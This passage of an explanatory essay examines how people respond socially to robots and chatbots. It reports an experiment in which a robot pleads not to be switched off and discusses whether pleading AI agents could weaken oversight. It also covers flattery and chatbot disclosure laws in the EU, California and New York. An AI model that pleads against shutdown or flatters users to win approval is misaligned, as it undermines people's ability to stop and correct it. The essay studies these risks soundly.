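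Developers can also ask people to choose between two answers, because people can't then be kind to one without being harsh to the other. Neither precaution would remove the effect of flattery. If a chatbot persuades a user that he was right in a quarrel, he may sincerely think it gave good advice, and would then rate it highly on any form.

### Stopping a machine that objects

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether people hesitate to switch off a machine that has behaved socially. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about its birthday with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. An experimenter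 in another room chose its replies from a script.

The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not, a difference of 28 percentage points (95% interval roughly 13 to 43). The robot's earlier manner did not significantly affect the choice, so the plea seems to have mattered more than general friendliness. But only 14 people left the robot on, too few to rule out a moderate effect of its manner.

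The plea also delayed people who did try to switch the robot off, from an average of 4.7 seconds to 10.0. People who heard the plea waited 14.4 seconds if the robot had been businesslike and 6.2 if it had been sociable, although Horstmann and colleagues had expected the longest hesitation after a sociable conversation. They suggested that an emotional plea clashed with the impression the businesslike robot had made. If so, some of the delay reflects puzzlement rather than sympathy. The plea did not significantly delay people with very negative attitudes towards robots.

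Participants gave various reasons for leaving the robot on. Some felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about doing something wrong, or said that they had a choice. The experimenter had just told them that the computer was still saving data, so the robot's unexpected "No!" might have sounded like a warning. A useful control would be a robot that asked people to leave it on for a practical reason, without claiming to be afraid.

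The experiment is also a poor model of an emergency, because leaving the robot on did no harm. Even so, 70% of the people who heard the plea tried to switch it off. People seem to resist even less when someone in authority tells them to mistreat a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a robot. All of them went to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human victim. In another study, everyone who was told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so.

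The participants who gave the shocks were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot but continued. This fits the finding that people feel less guilt towards machines than towards humans. Sympathy for a machine may therefore delay people mainly when shutting it down is optional and nothing seems to be at stake. An operator clearly told to shut down a faulty system would probably do so, though this is an inference from experiments with toys and small robots.

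Correcting or blaming a machine is different from switching it off. The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found that people hold machines less responsible than humans, so when a machine makes an error, they could look for a fault in its design or let the error pass. In the image-labelling experiment, people comforted a humanlike chatbot after it made eight mistakes in a row. The experiment did not test whether sympathy made them less likely to report the mistakes or replace the chatbot.

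The question matters more in practice for AI agents, LLM systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Five extra seconds hardly matter with a robot sitting on a table, but an agent could delete files or send messages in that time. To test whether social behaviour weakens oversight, researchers could have people supervise an agent that starts to make serious mistakes. When they tried to stop it, the agent would plead, give a practical reason for continuing, or stop without comment.

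Sometimes the agent should have a good reason to continue, for example because stopping halfway would corrupt a database. Good supervisors would let it finish in those cases and stop it in the others, so counting how often people pressed the button would not be enough. Another group could supervise a human assistant who made the same mistakes, to test whether people find it easier to interrupt a machine.

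### What the disclosure rules require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that users know when they are dealing with AI. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) describes the rule's aim as reducing the risk of deception and manipulation. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

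American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve state laws passed by September required companies to tell users they are communicating with an AI system. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires this notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. Skadden (2025), in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill would have required reminders for everyone.

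New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice for every user at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, but users cannot sue. California allows users to sue if they suffer an injury.

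California and New York have since passed laws that restrict how companion chatbots behave with minors. California's governor signed *SB 1119* (reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026) in September. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. New York's governor signed *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) in October.

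| Rule | Who it covers | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People dealing with an AI system | Design that lets users know they are dealing with AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 243 | All users of companion chatbots | A notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | In effect |
| | Users known to be minors | Disclosure, and a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | SB 1119 deletes this rule |
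| California SB 1119 | Minors | Periodic notices, default time limits, and measures against excessive flattery and claims to have feelings | Main design rules start on 1 July 2027 |
| New York section 1702 | All users of AI companions | A notice at the start and at least every three hours | In effect since 5 November 2025 |
| New York S. 9051-B | Minors | No flattery, simulated human emotion or claims of a personal relationship | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

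California may have weaker protection for minors for six months, unless another law fills the gap. Most of the state's new laws take effect on 1 January. If the deletion of the three-hour reminder does too, its replacement will not start until six months later.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI system corrects a mistake about who or what is replying. People who know this can still treat the system socially out of habit, because they believe it has feelings, or because they are pretending. Article 50 and California's reasonable-person test therefore protect against deception. They matter for people who would otherwise be fooled, since experiments that changed only what participants were told about their partner found that people behave differently when they think a human is replying.

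Repeating the notice makes sense if people know they are talking to a machine but lose sight of it during a conversation, as the mindless-habit explanation holds. Even then, three hours is a long interval. Someone who talks to an AI companion for two hours every evening would have to be shown New York's notice only at the start of each conversation, before they have had much time to forget.

New York's notice also only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human. Someone who believes that AI systems can have feelings could agree with that statement every day and still hold the belief. To change it, a notice would have to address feelings directly and give the user a reason to accept the claim.

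### Whether reminders help or harm

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in an opinion paper in February 2026 that repeated reminders may be ineffective and could harm some users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasons:

- People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions are not human, and they become attached anyway.
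- People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them. Confiding makes them feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment.
- Some users get comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is not a person. A reminder could make an isolated user feel more alone.
- In extreme cases, telling users that their companion does not exist in this reality could encourage suicidal thoughts. Campos-Castillo cited the final message of a young person who had died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

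The first point has good support. Many of the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed were deeply attached to a companion that they did not regard as a person, so reminding them that it isn't one would not correct a false belief.

The evidence on confiding is less consistent. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more when they thought a chatbot was human. The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found no average difference in self-disclosure. People may prefer a machine for embarrassing subjects and a person for others. These studies cast doubt on the general claim that people confide more in machines, but they didn't test what a reminder does. They changed whether people thought a human was there, whereas a reminder tells most companion users something they already know.

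The warnings about distress are plausible but rest on weaker evidence. One person's final message cannot establish that a reminder caused or worsened suicidal thoughts, but it does give companies a reason to be careful about sending automatic notices during a crisis. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo thought some reminders could be useful and that the risk depended on the subject of the conversation. They called for research on timing, and Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, adds that researchers also need to find the best wording.

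Supporters could reply that reminders are easy to add, and that a notice most users ignore may still help the few who are confused. That is a good argument for an opening notice but a weaker one for repeated notices, because those reach the users who talk longest, who may also be the most attached or isolated.

A trial could randomly assign users of companion chatbots to see no notice, a reminder that the chatbot is not human, or a suggestion to take a break. The last two need separate groups because California's three-hour reminder combined them, and if people spent less time with the chatbot after seeing it, the suggestion to take a break might be the only reason. Researchers would have to measure loneliness and distress over several weeks as well as time spent, since a user who spends less time with the chatbot but feels worse has not necessarily benefited.

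Such a trial could detect common effects but would probably miss rare ones. If reminders caused a crisis in one user in 1,000, and 400 people received them, there would be a two-in-three chance that none of the 400 had one. Companies would still need to monitor what happened after introducing reminders on a large scale.

### Changing the chatbot instead

Companies could leave out the features that prompt social responses instead of reminding people to resist those responses. The explanations lead to different predictions about the two approaches.

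| Why people respond socially | Reminder that it is a machine | Removing flattery, emotional claims and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| They think it is human | Helps if they notice and believe it | May help, because less suggests a person |
| Mindless habit | Helps briefly | Helps if these cues set off the habit |
| Mindless reflex | Little effect | Helps if these cues set off the reflex |
| Belief that the machine has feelings | Little effect unless it changes that belief | Removes one reason for the belief, but may not change minds already made up |
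| Pretence | Little lasting effect | Leaves less of a character to play along with |

Changing the design looks more promising under most of these explanations, and there is experimental evidence that design affects attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, relationship-seeking versions of the model made people feel better understood, more comfortable revealing personal information and more inclined to rely on it. Assignment was random, so the model's behaviour caused these differences.

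However, attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, so a company that toned down only the most extreme displays of emotion might make users more attached to its chatbot. This matters for California's rule, which targets praise that is "excessive" and out of proportion, whereas New York's covers flattery in general. Kirk and colleagues studied adults, but the laws protect minors, who may respond differently. They also noted that growing attachment is not necessarily harmful, since human relationships deepen too.

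Design restrictions also have drawbacks. Isolated users might be as upset by a companion that suddenly became cold as by a reminder that it was not human. The rules are also hard to apply. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) said that several of New York's categories were broad or undefined, leaving it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot's "well done" is useful feedback when a pupil answers correctly, but a regulator might call it flattery when the answer is wrong.

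Some restrictions are easier to define. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) advises designers of companion chatbots for teenagers to ensure that the chatbot shows no neediness or distress when someone leaves. A plea like Nao's would break this rule. The paper also recommends clear ways to delete the chatbot's memories and end the relationship without guilt. California will require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks, and New York will ban emotional appeals to minors.

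These laws would not stop an AI agent at work from pleading with its supervisor, because the design rules protect minors and both states exempt many systems that businesses use internally. Developers would have to set that limit themselves. They could bar an agent from saying that it is afraid of being switched off, but still let it warn that stopping now would leave a payment half finished, since its supervisor needs to know that.
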